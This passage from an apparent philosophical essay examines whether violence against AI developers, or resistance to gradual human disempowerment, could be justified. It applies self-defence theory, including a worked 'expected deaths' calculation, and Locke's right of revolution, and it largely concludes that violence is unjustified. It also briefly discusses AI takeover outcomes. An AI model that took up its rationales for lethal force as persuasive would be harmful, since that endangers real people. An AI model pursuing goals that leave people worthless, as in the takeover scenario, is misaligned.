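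Davidson also concedes that extrapolating from today's friendly chatbots is too optimistic. He expects future models to learn mostly from automated tasks, such as writing software, that reward productivity. An AI with such drives might bear people no ill will and still use the future for something people would find almost worthless. It might also have no use for people, whereas most human rulers would probably want some others around. AI takeover therefore seems more likely than human takeover to end in extinction, but less likely to end in deliberate cruelty. His argument is a good reason not to treat human rule as the safe option, but it is too speculative to establish which kind of takeover is worse.

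### Compared with gradual disempowerment

A human takeover is likely to be crueller than a gradual loss of control. A dictator may want to hurt particular people, and one who trusted nobody would probably want a secret police, which the comfortable version of gradual disempowerment does not have. A society that humans no longer control would mostly harm people by neglect, though neglect can still kill if people can no longer afford food or energy.

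Under a dictator, a human still makes the decisions, but everyone else may have less say than they would in a society where AI runs things and still consults them. The ruler or an heir might have a change of heart, whereas in a fully disempowered society there might be no human with the power to change course.

The chance of recovering from a coup or a gradual loss of control depends on timing, because either could become permanent once the state no longer needed people. People would usually notice a coup and know whom to resist, but the new ruler would be looking for resistance and trying to crush it. A gradual loss of control gives people more time to reverse it, and at first nobody may be trying to stop them. However, they may not notice the danger, and Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from automation to oppose any reversal.

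Gradual disempowerment could also make it easier for a dictator to take power. Once AI has replaced most soldiers, officials and workers, they can no longer stop a coup by refusing to cooperate. Accepting a gradual loss of control because it seems gentler than the alternatives therefore also means accepting a higher risk of tyranny.

### How each response changes the risk of tyranny

Unrestrained development leaves the strongest AI systems with whoever wins the race to build them. Several companies or countries can check one another if they have similarly capable systems, but if one pulls far ahead, outsiders have to rely on its leaders' restraint.

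Private violence could easily make matters worse. Governments tend to respond to attacks with emergency powers, and frightened people may welcome those powers. Bostrom expected that if terrorists destroyed a few great cities, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. Attacks on AI companies would be far smaller and would presumably provoke a milder reaction, but they would still give the companies a reason to work more secretly and under state protection. That would bring political leaders and AI companies closer together, and fewer outsiders could see what they were doing.

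The leaders of a successful revolt would have to stop anyone from rebuilding advanced AI. To do that, they would need intrusive powers just when the old legal limits on government had broken down.

A ban would keep the technology from would-be dictators if everyone obeyed it, but somebody has to enforce it. Bostrom considered how much enforcement might be necessary if a new invention let any individual cause mass destruction. States would have to catch nearly every plotter in advance, and some global authority would have to make every state do so. In his most extreme illustration, everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and AI checks the recordings for suspicious behaviour. This would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of the world's GDP.

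Bostrom warned that if a bad enough ideology captured a world government, there might be no other country left to show that a better system was possible. He said that even a surveillance network kept on standby would amount to "turnkey totalitarianism". He argued that the threat of catastrophic technology was a reason to build these powers, but he did not say whether it outweighed the reasons against them.

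A ban on superintelligence would need much less surveillance as long as training takes large datacentres, because inspectors could track chips without monitoring people's homes. If better methods let small groups build dangerous AI on ordinary computers, restricting hardware would do little good because it would already be everywhere, and enforcement would start to resemble the mass surveillance in Bostrom's illustration.

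Caplan worries that fear of catastrophe will push governments into policies that a totalitarian could later take over. His objection is strongest against a ban run by a single world authority, because a treaty among rival states would preserve the outside competition that has helped bring down past regimes. But a treaty does not guarantee a balance of power, and Bostrom acknowledges that one dominant superpower could in theory impose the necessary controls on everyone else.

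Exemptions from a ban could be as dangerous as its enforcement. Some people want to merge AI development into one central project, either to protect it from foreign spies or to end the race between companies. A ban that exempted this project would give its leaders exclusive access to the strongest AI. If a head of government ran the project, the exemption would benefit the kind of person involved in most of the risk that nonplus estimates.

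Splitting up control would help prevent rule by a few. Bostrom suggested surveillance systems that work only if several independent parties agree, and that show each party only the information it needs. He left open how likely such safeguards were to work in practice. An AI treaty could similarly give each rival government a veto over large training runs. Bostrom also argued that a careful surveillance system built in calm times might reduce the risk of totalitarianism by preventing a harsher one from being built in a crisis. That favours passing a narrow law early, while courts and voters can still correct it.

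## When the ethics of self-defence permits force against a deadly risk

Extinction gives the strongest case for force of any outcome AI might bring, because almost everyone except strict pacifists accepts that people may sometimes kill to save lives. Philosophers have worked out in some detail when such killing is permissible. Suppose AI developers' work carries a 10% risk of killing everyone. Would the ordinary tests for defensive force then allow anyone to harm the developers?

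### Two ways to justify harming someone

If a jealous man is trying to murder someone, the victim may kill him when there is no other way to survive. The attacker has no grounds for complaint and may not fight back, and nobody owes his family compensation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021, revised September 2026) calls this a liability justification. A person is liable when they have lost their usual right not to be harmed because they are responsible for an unjust threat. Being liable to be killed is different from deserving it. *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing* (McMahan 2005) points out that if someone deserves to die, there is a reason to kill them even when everyone could survive, whereas liability gives no such reason.

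The other justification is the lesser evil. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and an engineer can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one worker. The worker has done nothing to lose the right not to be killed. If the engineer may divert the trolley, it is because saving the five outweighs that right, and somebody still owes the worker's family compensation. The good has to be much greater than the harm for this justification to apply.

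Defensive force must also be proportionate and necessary. It is proportionate if the harm it causes is not excessive compared with the harm it averts, so nobody may use a flamethrower to prevent a slap. It is necessary if nothing less harmful would avert the threat about as well, so killing an attacker is wrong if breaking his arm would stop him.

### Whether developers are liable

Few AI developers want to hurt anyone, so whether force against them is permissible depends largely on what makes a person liable to defensive force. The legal theorist Kimberly Ferzan defends the strictest view, that only blameworthy people are liable. At the other extreme, the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson held that anyone who will violate another person's right to life unless stopped is liable, even someone the wind has blown down a well toward a person trapped at the bottom.

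McMahan takes a middle position, on which people are liable if they are morally responsible for an unjust threat, whether or not they are to blame. His example is a careful driver whose well-maintained car goes out of control and heads for a pedestrian. The driver chose to drive, knowing that this carried a tiny risk to others. One of the two has to suffer the harm, and McMahan thinks it fairer that the driver does. He treats the case differently if a villain has secretly wired a man's phone to a bomb, because the man had no reason to think a call could hurt anyone.

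The heads of AI companies cannot claim, as the phone owner can, that they didn't know of the risk. In 2015 Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", as Platformer recalled. A 10% risk would also be far larger than the risk a careful driver imposes. It is closer to the risk imposed by someone who loads one bullet into a ten-chamber revolver, points it at a stranger and pulls the trigger. Most people would accept that the stranger may fight back, even though the gun probably won't fire.

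But the gunman acts alone, the danger is seconds away, and stopping him ends it. In McMahan's example, too, the car has already veered towards the pedestrian. Nobody may blow up a careful driver on a clear road because the car might fail later. A developer whose systems are still under control is between the careful driver and the gunman, because the risk is much greater than the driver's but the harm has not begun and may never come.

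Developers might reply that everyone benefits from their work. The philosopher Jonathan Quong thinks the careful driver keeps the usual rights, because the overall benefits of prudent driving justify its risks. Bazargan (2014), in *Killing Minimally Responsible Threats*, makes a similar exception for a paramedic whose ambulance goes out of control, since people would agree to the risk in return for having ambulances. At a 10% risk of extinction, this defence is weak, because a town would not agree to an ambulance service that had a one in ten chance of killing all its residents.

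Someone who joins an AI company to make its systems safer has a better defence. If her work lowers the risk, she is not threatening anybody. McMahan and several other philosophers also hold that people who act with justification do not become liable to defensive force even when they endanger others, though some disagree. An attacker outside the company could rarely tell whether a particular employee's work raises or lowers the risk.

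Extinction would also prevent future generations from being born. Many philosophers doubt that anyone can wrong a person who never exists, but Bowen and Goodrich argue in *In defense of no one* that a person can be liable to defensive force without wronging anyone, as long as the act is impermissible. They imagine an official who chooses to use up resources, so that the people alive in a few centuries are different from, and worse off than, those who would have existed if she had conserved them. Her choice makes nobody worse off than they would otherwise have been, yet it seems that others could use some force to stop her without wronging her. If that is right, the loss of future generations could add to a developer's liability, though it would not make an attack more likely to prevent that loss.

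### How responsibility spreads

No single person would cause extinction through AI. Executives decide what to build, engineers build it, investors pay for it, and users supply revenue.

People who contribute to a harm only indirectly can still be liable to defensive force. If one woman makes arrows and another dips them in poison for an archer who is shooting at someone, both seem as liable as the archer. McMahan's example is an official who writes specious legal arguments for torture. A prisoner facing torture could permissibly harm the official if that would somehow prevent it. A murderer's mother also contributed to the murder, by having a child, but she is clearly not liable. McMahan does not settle exactly which causal links make a person responsible. Executives who order the training of a system they think dangerous look more like the official than the mother.

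Investors and users are less directly involved in creating the risk. In the ethics of war, several writers argue that ordinary civilians contribute too little to an unjust war to be liable to be killed, even though their taxes help fund it. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe contributes less to AI development than most taxpayers do to a war.

A small contribution is not always an excuse either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who holds his victim down in a bath while 110 paid helpers each pour in a litre of water. A hundred litres are enough to drown the victim, so no single helper makes a difference. Yet it seems the victim may kill a helper if there is no other way to escape. Bazargan explains such cases by arguing that when people cooperate towards a shared aim, each can be fully responsible for what they all do. When people act separately and no single contribution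 is needed for the harm, he suggests each may be responsible only for their own part.

Employees of an AI company certainly cooperate, so their responsibility can't simply be divided by the number of staff. But their shared aim is to build a product, whereas the helpers at the bath know they are taking part in a murder. A closer comparison is a lookout for bank robbers who falls asleep during the robbery while the rest of the gang threatens to kill a witness. The lookout joined a robbery, not a murder, and contributed nothing to either. Even so, many people think a passer-by may shoot the lookout if that is the only way to save the witness. But the lookout had joined a serious crime, while building AI is legal and many of the people who do it think it is good for the world. It is therefore much less clear that each of them is responsible for a disaster that none of them wants.

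### What sincere disagreement changes

Bazargan gives the most exact account of people who knowingly impose a small risk while reasonably believing that they act rightly. He calls them minimally responsible threateners, and proposes a limit on what others may do to them on grounds of liability:

*Maximum liability = harm threatened × degree of responsibility*

On a scale of responsibility from 0% (someone whom a tornado throws onto a bystander) to 100% (a fully culpable murderer), Bazargan puts minimally responsible people at 5–10% for illustration. A careful driver who is 5% responsible for a threat to a pedestrian's life is liable to no more force than someone who deliberately set out to do 5% as much harm as killing, perhaps by breaking a wrist. Bazargan still permits the pedestrian to kill the driver to survive, but as the lesser evil, and the driver's family would then have a claim to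 compensation.

The result changes when many lives are at stake. Bazargan imagines a woman who is paid to transport explosives by road. She takes every reasonable precaution, but an explosion occurs and threatens 20 people. If she is 5% responsible, the harm she is liable to suffer is limited to 5% of 20 deaths, or one death, so she is liable to be killed.

On this account, sincere disagreement about the risk lowers a developer's liability, but the number of potential victims raises it again. If AI were certain to kill 8 billion people and an executive were 5% responsible, the limit on the executive's liability would be 400 million deaths. Bazargan's percentages are only illustrations, and he thinks people can measure responsibility only coarsely. Quong denies that excuses should lower liability at all. He finds it odd that a victim would be allowed to use less force against an attacker whose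 friends had secretly given him alcohol than against an equally violent sober one.

The belief also has to be reasonable. Bazargan counts negligent or reckless people as culpable. Someone who stands to make a fortune from a belief has a particular duty to check it. An executive who privately put the risk at 10% and told the public it was zero could not claim an honest mistake.

Some philosophers think it unfair to hold people liable for taking a risk that their evidence permitted. In *Defensive Liability Without Culpability*, Bazargan (2016) answers with the example of an injured walker who breaks a window to get into an empty cabin and find bandages. The walker acts rightly but still has to pay for the window. In the same way, he argues, people who risk the safety of others should bear some of the burden if that risk leads to harm.

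That argument also applies to anyone who attacks a developer. McMahan and Bazargan both describe a householder who reasonably mistakes an innocent stranger for the stranger's twin, a dangerous killer, and attacks him. The householder has risked the stranger's life and is liable to defensive force. Someone who killed a developer because of a 10% risk would, by their own estimate, have a 90% chance of killing a person whose work would never have killed anybody. Police or guards could use force to stop the attack.

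### Acting on a contested estimate

Estimates of the risk vary widely. The blog post *On AI Doom* collects several, including 20% for extinction from Elon Musk and 50% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. It also quotes Amodei's 25%, which is for a "really, really bad outcome" and so may include disasters that people would survive. Other people think the risk is negligible. All these estimates are personal judgements, whereas a person defending themselves against a gunman can see the threat directly.

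Most philosophical work on self-defence is about what people may do given the actual facts. Less of it covers people who are unsure of the facts, though that literature is growing. A rule that let people kill based on their own estimate of a risk would have to apply to everyone whose estimate was sincere. Some people who bombed abortion clinics said they were preventing the murder of unborn children, as *You can't trust violence* notes. The rule would also permit attacks by people on the other side of the AI debate. According to *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, some supporters of faster development say that anyone who delays AI is a murderer, because AI could cure diseases. Someone who believed this could estimate how many deaths a campaigner for a pause was responsible for.

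One commenter under *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* took the opposite view, arguing that people with no other recourse will defend themselves, and that nobody should hope that sane people with good arguments will hold back against those who "seem to be trying to kill everyone". This is a serious argument for people living under a tyranny that ignores its own laws, but it does not fit a country where opponents of AI can still campaign, sue and vote.

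An attacker would also claim to be defending billions of people who never asked for it. Several philosophers think that third parties may not defend a victim who validly refuses help. On one version of this view, a defender cannot justify harming a bystander by counting the benefit to anyone who has refused it. If killing one bystander is acceptable to save five people in a falling lift but not to save four, it becomes wrong when one of the five refuses to be saved.

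The lack of consent gives developers less protection than it might seem to. Even if only 1% of humanity wanted to be defended, that is 80 million people, and a 10% risk to them means 8 million expected deaths. The lack of consent matters more for the consequences of the attack, such as a government crackdown or a more secretive industry, because everyone would have to live with those, including the people who had refused the defence.

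### Necessity, success and imminence

Proportionality is the easiest test to meet when the threat is extinction, because no harm to one person compares with the deaths of 8 billion. But an attack that doesn't reduce the risk of extinction fails the test, however terrible extinction would be.

Necessity depends on the odds in a similar way. Suppose that killing an attacker has a 90% chance of saving the victim and breaking his arm has a 10% chance. Killing seems necessary, since breaking his arm will probably fail. If breaking his arm has a 70% chance, killing becomes much harder to justify. Private violence against AI developers has to be compared with campaigning, legislation and treaties in the same way. The evidence suggests that rivals would replace any developer who was attacked and that lawful means are still open. If so, the violence is not necessary.

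Philosophers give different reasons for ruling out force that would be completely futile. If a poisoner has given someone a fatal dose with no antidote, killing the poisoner cannot save the victim. On McMahan's view, the poisoner is not liable to defensive killing, because liability covers only the harm needed to avert the threat. Others think that even guilty people keep a humanitarian right to be spared serious harm when sparing them requires little sacrifice. Still others hold that the poisoner has lost the right to complain, but that pointless killing is wrong anyway.

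A man surrounded by killers may surely shoot one or two of them before he dies, even if it won't save him, and many people find this exception hard to give up. Some philosophers say that he is defending his honour, and others that he is protesting against the wrong. Neither explanation justifies attacking an AI developer. The killers are deliberately murdering the man, and his shooting back puts nobody else in more danger, whereas an attack on a developer might increase the danger to everybody.

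The law of self-defence usually also requires the threat to be imminent. Force against an imminent threat is pre-emptive, while force against one that may arise later is preventive. McMahan raises several questions about preventive force without settling them, such as whether intending to kill someone in the future already makes a person liable to force, and whether it matters that the person has begun to prepare. Even if the answer to both were yes, most AI developers would not be liable, because they don't intend to kill anyone.

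Imminence matters mainly because a distant threat leaves time to gather evidence and try gentler means. There might be no clear last moment for defence against superintelligence. Yudkowsky warns that people may not learn of a problem until it is much too late. The lack of imminence is therefore a strong argument against force only while other means could still work.

### The 800-deaths calculation

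A simple calculation seems to get round all of this. With 8 billion people alive, a 10% risk of extinction amounts to 800 million expected deaths. If one contributor is responsible for a millionth of the risk, that person's share is 800:

*8,000,000,000 × 0.10 × 0.000001 = 800*

Killing one person to prevent 800 deaths looks like an easy decision. Bazargan suggests, for illustration, that a lesser-evil justification for intentionally killing an innocent person might require saving ten others, and 800 is 80 times that number. His case of the woman transporting explosives also looks like a precedent, since he multiplies deaths by a percentage and concludes that she is liable.

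But Bazargan's percentage measures how responsible someone is for a harm, on a scale from pure accident to murder, whereas the millionth in the calculation is a share of the work. Also, in his example the explosion has already happened and is threatening people, and he asks what others may do to her to save those people.

Preventing 800 expected deaths does not by itself justify killing someone under rights-based views, even if the number is right. On these views, a person keeps the right to life until they do something to lose it, and the benefit to others does not show that they have. A lesser-evil justification can override the right, but it requires more than a favourable total. The worker's death in the trolley case is certain to save five people, whereas there are no 800 identifiable people whom this killing would save. Removing a millionth of a 10% risk of extinction gives the attacker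 only a one-in-ten-million chance of preventing it.

The calculation would also justify killing far too many people. Anyone with more than one 800-millionth of the responsibility would account for more than one expected death. Suppose that shareholders bear a tenth of the responsibility and that the companies are worth $5 trillion. A pensioner with $100,000 in shares would then account for 1.6 expected deaths. If a million people contributed equally, the calculation would justify killing all of them. Bazargan's account avoids this result for people who are only minimally responsible. Killing each of them overrides that person's rights, and these wrongs add up, so killing many of them soon stops being the lesser evil.

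Some people who believe in rights think that rights give way when enough lives are at stake, and that a tiny chance of saving everyone is worth as much as saving 800 people for certain. For them, it matters a great deal whether the killing would really prevent 800 deaths.

It almost certainly would not. The attack averts only the part of the victim's contribution that nobody else restores, and any backlash has to be subtracted:

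*Expected lives saved = (800 × share nobody restores) − expected deaths added by the backlash*

If colleagues and competitors replace 99.9% of the lost work, the first term falls from 800 to 0.8, which is less than the one life taken. If they replace all of it, the first term is zero. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky similarly argues that shutting down 5% of AI research would not save 5% of the people, because everyone would still die, only slightly later. A delay is useful if people use it to pass laws or make AI safer, but an attack could make both harder.

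The backlash could easily outweigh the benefit. If it raised the risk of extinction from 10% to 10.00001%, it would add 800 expected deaths and cancel the supposed gain. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* describes how this might happen. Companies would probably keep anyone sympathetic to safety concerns away from their leaders, and the stigma could drive cautious researchers out of the field, leaving it to people who worry less. Nobody can measure a change of 0.00001 percentage points, but the benefit in the original calculation is no larger, so anyone who counts it has to count the backlash too.

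An attacker might hope that killing one person would frighten others out of the industry, which would have a larger effect than stopping that person's work. The moral objections to the killing would then be stronger, because the victim would die as a means of influencing other people. Many philosophers think this is harder to justify than harming someone to stop them from posing a threat. Some also hold that people are liable only to force that averts threats to which they themselves contribute.

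### Whether believers in extinction risk must favour violence

Critics such as the writer for Dossier think people who expect AI to kill everyone are inconsistent if they reject violence. Mowshowitz collects blunter versions of this objection in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*. One person wrote that believers who won't use violence are cowards, and another that fearing extinction while ruling out force is "not coherent". He describes this as a trap, because the critics treat believers who support violence as dangerous and dismiss those who oppose it as insincere.

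The objection infers permission to use force from the size of the threat, and skips most of the tests in between. A person can consistently believe that AI will probably kill everyone, that its developers are to blame, and that attacking them is wrong because it would not reduce the danger. *You can't trust violence* takes almost exactly this view. It accuses AI companies of "recklessly and criminally endangering all of us", but its writer once phoned them to warn their security teams about an activist who seemed to have violent intentions. The writer expects terrorism to discredit the movement, justify crackdowns on dissent, and make public oversight and international cooperation harder.

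Yudkowsky compares violence against developers to killing puppies in the hope of curing a child's cancer. A commenter objected that nobody thinks puppies cause cancer, whereas an attacker may believe that a particular executive is speeding up AI. The commenter instead compared the attacker to someone who kills smokers to keep a daughter's cancer from returning. This comparison is fairer because smoking does cause cancer, but killing smokers still would not help the daughter.

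Yudkowsky's historical example is better. In 1945 many people feared that if every country acquired nuclear weapons, somebody would eventually use them. They worked for international controls, which offered some chance of reducing the danger, rather than attacking the owners of uranium mines to prove that they were worried. Similarly, most people who think that abortion kills a child do not attack clinics, and few observers conclude from this that they are lying about their beliefs.

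The critics have a point about people who reject violence *only* because it would not work. If killing one person really would save everyone, and nothing else could, those people would have no objection left. Most of the philosophers discussed here would probably allow the killing in that case, either because the person was liable or as the lesser evil. Mowshowitz avoids the problem by holding that such violence would be wrong even if it worked, except when the state uses it to enforce the law. He says believers usually talk about effectiveness because almost everyone already agrees about the morality. His rule is consistent, but hard to defend in the imaginary case where one killing would save humanity. It is much easier to defend for real people, who cannot know they are in that case and have good reason to think they are not.

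## Whether loss of self-rule without killing can justify lethal force

A gradual loss of control might leave everyone alive and fairly rich. If so, anyone who wanted to resist it with lethal force could not claim to be saving lives and would have to show that self-rule itself is worth killing for.

### Bloodless invasion

Philosophers of war discuss a similar case, the bloodless invasion, in which a foreign army crosses the border to take over the government. The army will kill anyone who fights back but harm nobody who obeys. Most people assume that the invaded country may defend itself, and international law gives it that right.

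David Rodin, in *The Myth of National Self-Defence* (2014), argues that individuals' right to defend themselves cannot justify a war fought only to preserve self-rule. A person may kill to protect what philosophers call vital interests, which are interests in avoiding death, maiming, torture, rape, slavery or long-term expulsion from home. Nobody may kill to keep a wallet, and political rights may also not be important enough to justify killing. Lang, in *Against the Odds* (2024), imagines a man who uses force to stop someone from voting. The voter may perhaps struggle free, but it is much less clear that she may kill him to reach the polling station.

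One answer is that a country's shared way of life is worth more than any one person's vote. Rodin replies with the example of Cadbury, a chocolate company that had been independent since 1824 and whose Quaker founders' values had shaped everything from its products to the model village it built for workers. In February 2010 the American food company Kraft bought Cadbury in a hostile takeover, then closed a historic factory despite assurances that it would not. Nobody suggested that the staff could justifiably defend Cadbury with guns, and Rodin thinks they could not have done so even if Kraft had used fraud. If Kraft's agents had broken into an office and attacked a security guard, someone could have used force to save the guard's life, but the threat to Cadbury's independence would have added little or nothing to the justification. Democracy does not explain the difference between companies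 and states either, because the staff of John Lewis, a British retailer that its employees own and govern, could not justifiably kill to keep it independent.

Gradual disempowerment looks more like the Cadbury takeover than an invasion, because people may lose their influence through legal purchases and contracts, just as Cadbury's shareholders sold the company legally. But a Cadbury worker who disliked Kraft could find another job and still vote in British elections, whereas nobody could leave a world in which AI ran every government. Rodin also counts an attack that leaves people without a working state as a threat to their vital interests. A state run by AI might work very well, so on his view lethal force would become an option only if people were losing their homes, being enslaved or being killed.

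Seth Lazar, in *National Defence, Self-Defence, and the Problem of Political Aggression*, makes much the same argument but draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks any theory that forbids a country to resist a purely political invasion must be wrong, so national defence needs a justification that individual self-defence doesn't supply. The choice between the two conclusions depends on whether a reader is surer that countries may resist such invasions or that nobody may kill for a political right.

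### Threats that depend on resistance

An invader who will kill only those who fight is making a conditional threat, like a highwayman who demands "your money or your life". The English philosopher John Locke held that the victim may kill the highwayman, because someone who takes a person's liberty by force might take everything else once that person is in his power.

Rodin thinks a conditional threat is often a reason not to resist. He imagines an armed man who moves into a family's house, eats their food and makes them work for him. They could defeat him, but one of their children would probably die. Rodin suspects most people would say the family should not fight unless the man seems likely to kill one of them anyway. The man would bear most of the blame for the child's death, but the parents would still have to consider it. A government that resists an invader similarly gets many of its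 own citizens killed. Rodin gives little weight to deterrence, because its benefits are distant and uncertain, and an aggressor who expects resistance may come back with greater force or pick a weaker victim. He still regards political aggression as a great evil, and wants institutions other than war to prevent it.

Lang has two replies. The first is that the victim should not trust the intruder's promise, because the intruder has just shown that he would kill to get his way, and because he will be harder to resist once he is inside. The second is an argument from escalation. Suppose a mugger demands £50 and will kill anyone who refuses. The victim is not permitted to kill to keep £50, but he may push the mugger away. If the mugger then tries to kill him, he may kill in self-defence. Lang concludes that a victim who knows the mugger will respond this way may skip the earlier steps and kill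 him first.

The philosopher Cécile Fabre uses a similar argument for invaded countries, though in her version the defending soldiers generally start with non-lethal force. *Toward a Collectivist National Defense* objects that these soldiers could still surrender when the invaders reach for their guns, so they don't need to kill to save their lives. It adds that soldiers who shoot back at that point are defending themselves, and protect their country's independence only as a side effect.

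Helen Frowe defends wars for sovereignty in *Can Reductive Individualists Allow Defence Against Political Aggression?*, while holding that the same rules govern killing in war and killing between individuals. She had argued earlier that a person has to retreat from an attacker only when retreating requires little sacrifice, and that a country loses a great deal by giving in to an invader. This is a good answer to the idea that surrender is always better because it is peaceful. However, a large loss for a country may be a small one for each citizen, and a theory based on individual rights has to show that some people's own losses are grave enough to justify killing.

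The escalation argument gives opponents of AI little support, because no company threatens to kill people who refuse to use its products. Someone who broke into a datacentre might meet armed guards, but unlike the mugger, those guards would be protecting lawful property. The argument about trust fits better, because people who hand their police and armies over to AI may be unable to take them back, whatever anyone promised. But the intruder in Lang's example had already threatened murder, which a company selling useful software has not done.

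Without a conditional threat, Rodin's main reason for giving in also no longer applies. People who strike against automation or vote for limits on AI are not exposing their children to an invader's gunfire. Someone who accepts all of Rodin's claims about war can still resist gradual disempowerment by peaceful means.

### What self-rule is worth

In *Dignity, Self-Respect, and Bloodless Invasions*, Bazargan-Forward (2018) looks for an individual loss grave enough to justify lethal force. (The same philosopher proposed limits on liability in earlier work, under the name Bazargan.) Besides losing their votes, people whom an oppressive regime makes second-class citizens may come to believe that no life open to them is worth much. Bazargan-Forward thinks the permission to prevent this is as strong, or nearly as strong, as the permission to protect life and limb.

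Peaceful resistance might eventually bring such a regime down, but its victims may learn to accept their place first. In a 1944 survey, just after the great famine in Bengal, 45.6% of widowers rated their health as "ill" or "indifferent", but only 2.5% of widows did, although other evidence suggested that the widows were at least as badly off. The economist Amartya Sen attributed this to the women having absorbed norms that discounted their interests. People who adapt in this way may be fairly content, but Bazargan-Forward argues that they have still suffered a serious harm, because they hold false beliefs about what they can do and get little practice in deciding for themselves.

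A comfortable society run by AI could do some of this damage. If nobody needed people's judgement, they might stop exercising it, and their grandchildren might not notice the loss. But the regimes Bazargan-Forward has in mind treat some people as inferior to others, which an AI that outperforms everybody need not do. People still enjoy chess although computers have beaten the best players for decades, but nobody knows whether they would feel the same about being outclassed at everything. Bazargan-Forward also claims only that the loss of self-respect should count in deciding whether a war is justified, and that it may sometimes justify one that kills innocent people. On this view, not every bloodless invasion would cause enough of it to do so.

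The number of people affected also matters. Lang accepts that killing one saboteur would be justified if the alternative were the permanent abolition of democracy. He points out that a war multiplies the deaths along with the political losses, so the comparison does not automatically favour fighting. The saboteur example also assumes that one death would save democracy, but no single death would stop a gradual loss of control.

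*Toward a Collectivist National Defense* starts from goods that a people hold together, such as self-determination, and argues that adding up each citizen's share doesn't capture their value. This view fits gradual disempowerment, which mainly takes away collective power, and could explain why the loss would be grave even if each person barely noticed it. But if the good belongs to a whole people, it seems they should decide together whether to fight for it, and an individual who attacks without asking them takes that decision away from them.

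### The right of revolution

In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), Locke argued that rulers and legislators hold their power on trust. If they betray that trust, power returns to the people, who may set up a new government and fight for it if they have to.

Locke thought revolt was justified only after the people had suffered "a long train of abuses", all pointing the same way, so that they could see a design to subject them. Gradual disempowerment would also involve a long series of events, but perhaps with no design behind them. A firm that replaces its accountants with AI and a ministry that lets AI write its guidelines are not plotting to subject anyone, and voters may approve of both changes.

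Locke more directly rejected one kind of handover, a legislature's transfer of its lawmaking power to anyone else. He argued that the people gave the legislature that power without permission to pass it on. A parliament that gave an AI the final say over legislation would therefore betray the people's trust, however good the AI's laws were. It is less clear how he would have judged a parliament that passes AI-written bills without reading them.

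Locke also ruled out force while the law could still provide a remedy. Only people with no judge on earth to hear them could "appeal to Heaven", meaning that they could fight. In late 2026 opponents of AI can still go to court, lobby legislators and vote. These remedies could become useless without anybody abolishing them, for example if judges went on hearing cases but signed whatever ruling an AI had drafted. Locke also wrote that people have a right to prevent tyranny as well as to escape it, since it is a mockery to tell them to look after their liberty once they are slaves. This is the best support his theory gives opponents of gradual disempowerment, but he was writing about rulers whose intentions were already plain.

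Locke held that the people judge whether their rulers have broken the trust. He granted that even a single man could "appeal to Heaven", meaning resort to force, if he had no other recourse. But he thought one or a few oppressed men could not overturn a government while most people felt unaffected, and this reassured him that his theory would not cause constant rebellions. Someone who attacks an AI company in humanity's name does not have the people's judgement behind him.

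A gradual process might keep most people comfortable enough that they never reach that judgement. On Locke's theory, their contentment counts heavily against a revolt, but the widows in Bengal didn't complain either, even though they were badly off. Still, letting a minority disregard what everyone else says they want is dangerous, because any sect that believed the public was deluded could then start a war on the public's behalf.

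### The war against Charles I

The reader of Yudkowsky's 2026 essay who brought up the English Civil War thought Parliament's side was legitimate because it was faithful to norms that the king was violating, not because Parliament was already part of the state. The reader added that some states stop people from trusting one another enough to organise, and that violence by such states is unpredictable because they are hostile to accountability.

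Charles's opponents could name the rules he had broken. In 1628 he had accepted a petition that forbade taxation without Parliament's consent, but he then ruled without Parliament for 11 years and raised money without its consent.

But Parliament's standing mattered too. It had an elected chamber, and it could raise taxes and publish orders that people could read and obey. Without a similar institution, rebels have only their claim to be defending norms, which every rebel makes and the royalists made as well. Parliament's victory didn't preserve the norms either. In December 1648 the army expelled members who wanted to negotiate with the king. The remaining members set up the court that condemned him to death, and in 1653 Oliver Cromwell used soldiers to dissolve what was left of Parliament.

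Another reader suggested that the American revolutionaries declared a new government and then defended it, which seemed different from using violence to make an existing government do something. The fighting began in April 1775, more than a year before the Declaration of Independence, but the colonies already had elected assemblies, and the distinction is still useful. A country that kept human judges and officials and fought off outsiders who tried to impose rule by AI would be in the position of the invaded state, while someone who burns down an office to change a policy is not defending any government.

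Opponents of AI would also have to say which norms its developers have broken. A company that lies to regulators clearly breaks one. But most of what could lead to gradual disempowerment is legal, and people have never needed a rule that humans must govern, since nothing else has been able to.

### The missing aggressor

Unlike an invasion or Parliament's war against Charles I, gradual disempowerment may have no aggressor, so there may be nobody who is liable to defensive force.

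The people who contribute to the gradual loss of human control often lose by it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some philosophers deny that a careful driver must bear all the harm from an accident, because the pedestrian also chose to walk near traffic. With AI, almost everyone both adds to the risk and is exposed to it. A translator who loses work to AI may use it to prepare her tax return, and her pension fund may own shares in the company that built it.

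Politicians who could have kept control in human hands and did nothing may seem more responsible for its loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man, Jimmy, who is drowning while a woman, Sally, refuses to pull him out because she doesn't want to get her shoes wet. He can save himself only by knocking her into the river and climbing out over her, and a piranha will then eat one of her fingers. Sally had no duty to give up a finger to rescue him, but some philosophers think her refusal makes her liable to lose one now. A minister who refuses to take an easy precaution against losing control may likewise owe the public more than one who never had the chance. It doesn't follow that anyone may kill the minister. Sally loses only a finger, and knocking her in saves Jimmy, whereas killing the minister might not restore human control.

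If nobody is liable, someone could still defend force as the lesser evil, but that defense requires a large benefit and a good chance of achieving it. Killing an engineer or an official would not reverse a process that millions of people keep going. Destroying property needs less justification than killing, but it would not reverse the process either while customers still wanted the product.

The public's partial consent also complicates the case for force. People who buy AI products or vote for a party that favours AI have a claim that others should not override those choices by force, even though neither choice amounts to agreeing to give up self-rule. Cadbury's workers never agreed to the company's sale, but that gave them no right to use lethal force. Locke held that people cannot agree to become slaves, because they do not have that much power over their own lives. By analogy, no generation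 could bind its descendants to permanent rule by AI. Such an agreement would be void, but making it would not turn people into attackers.

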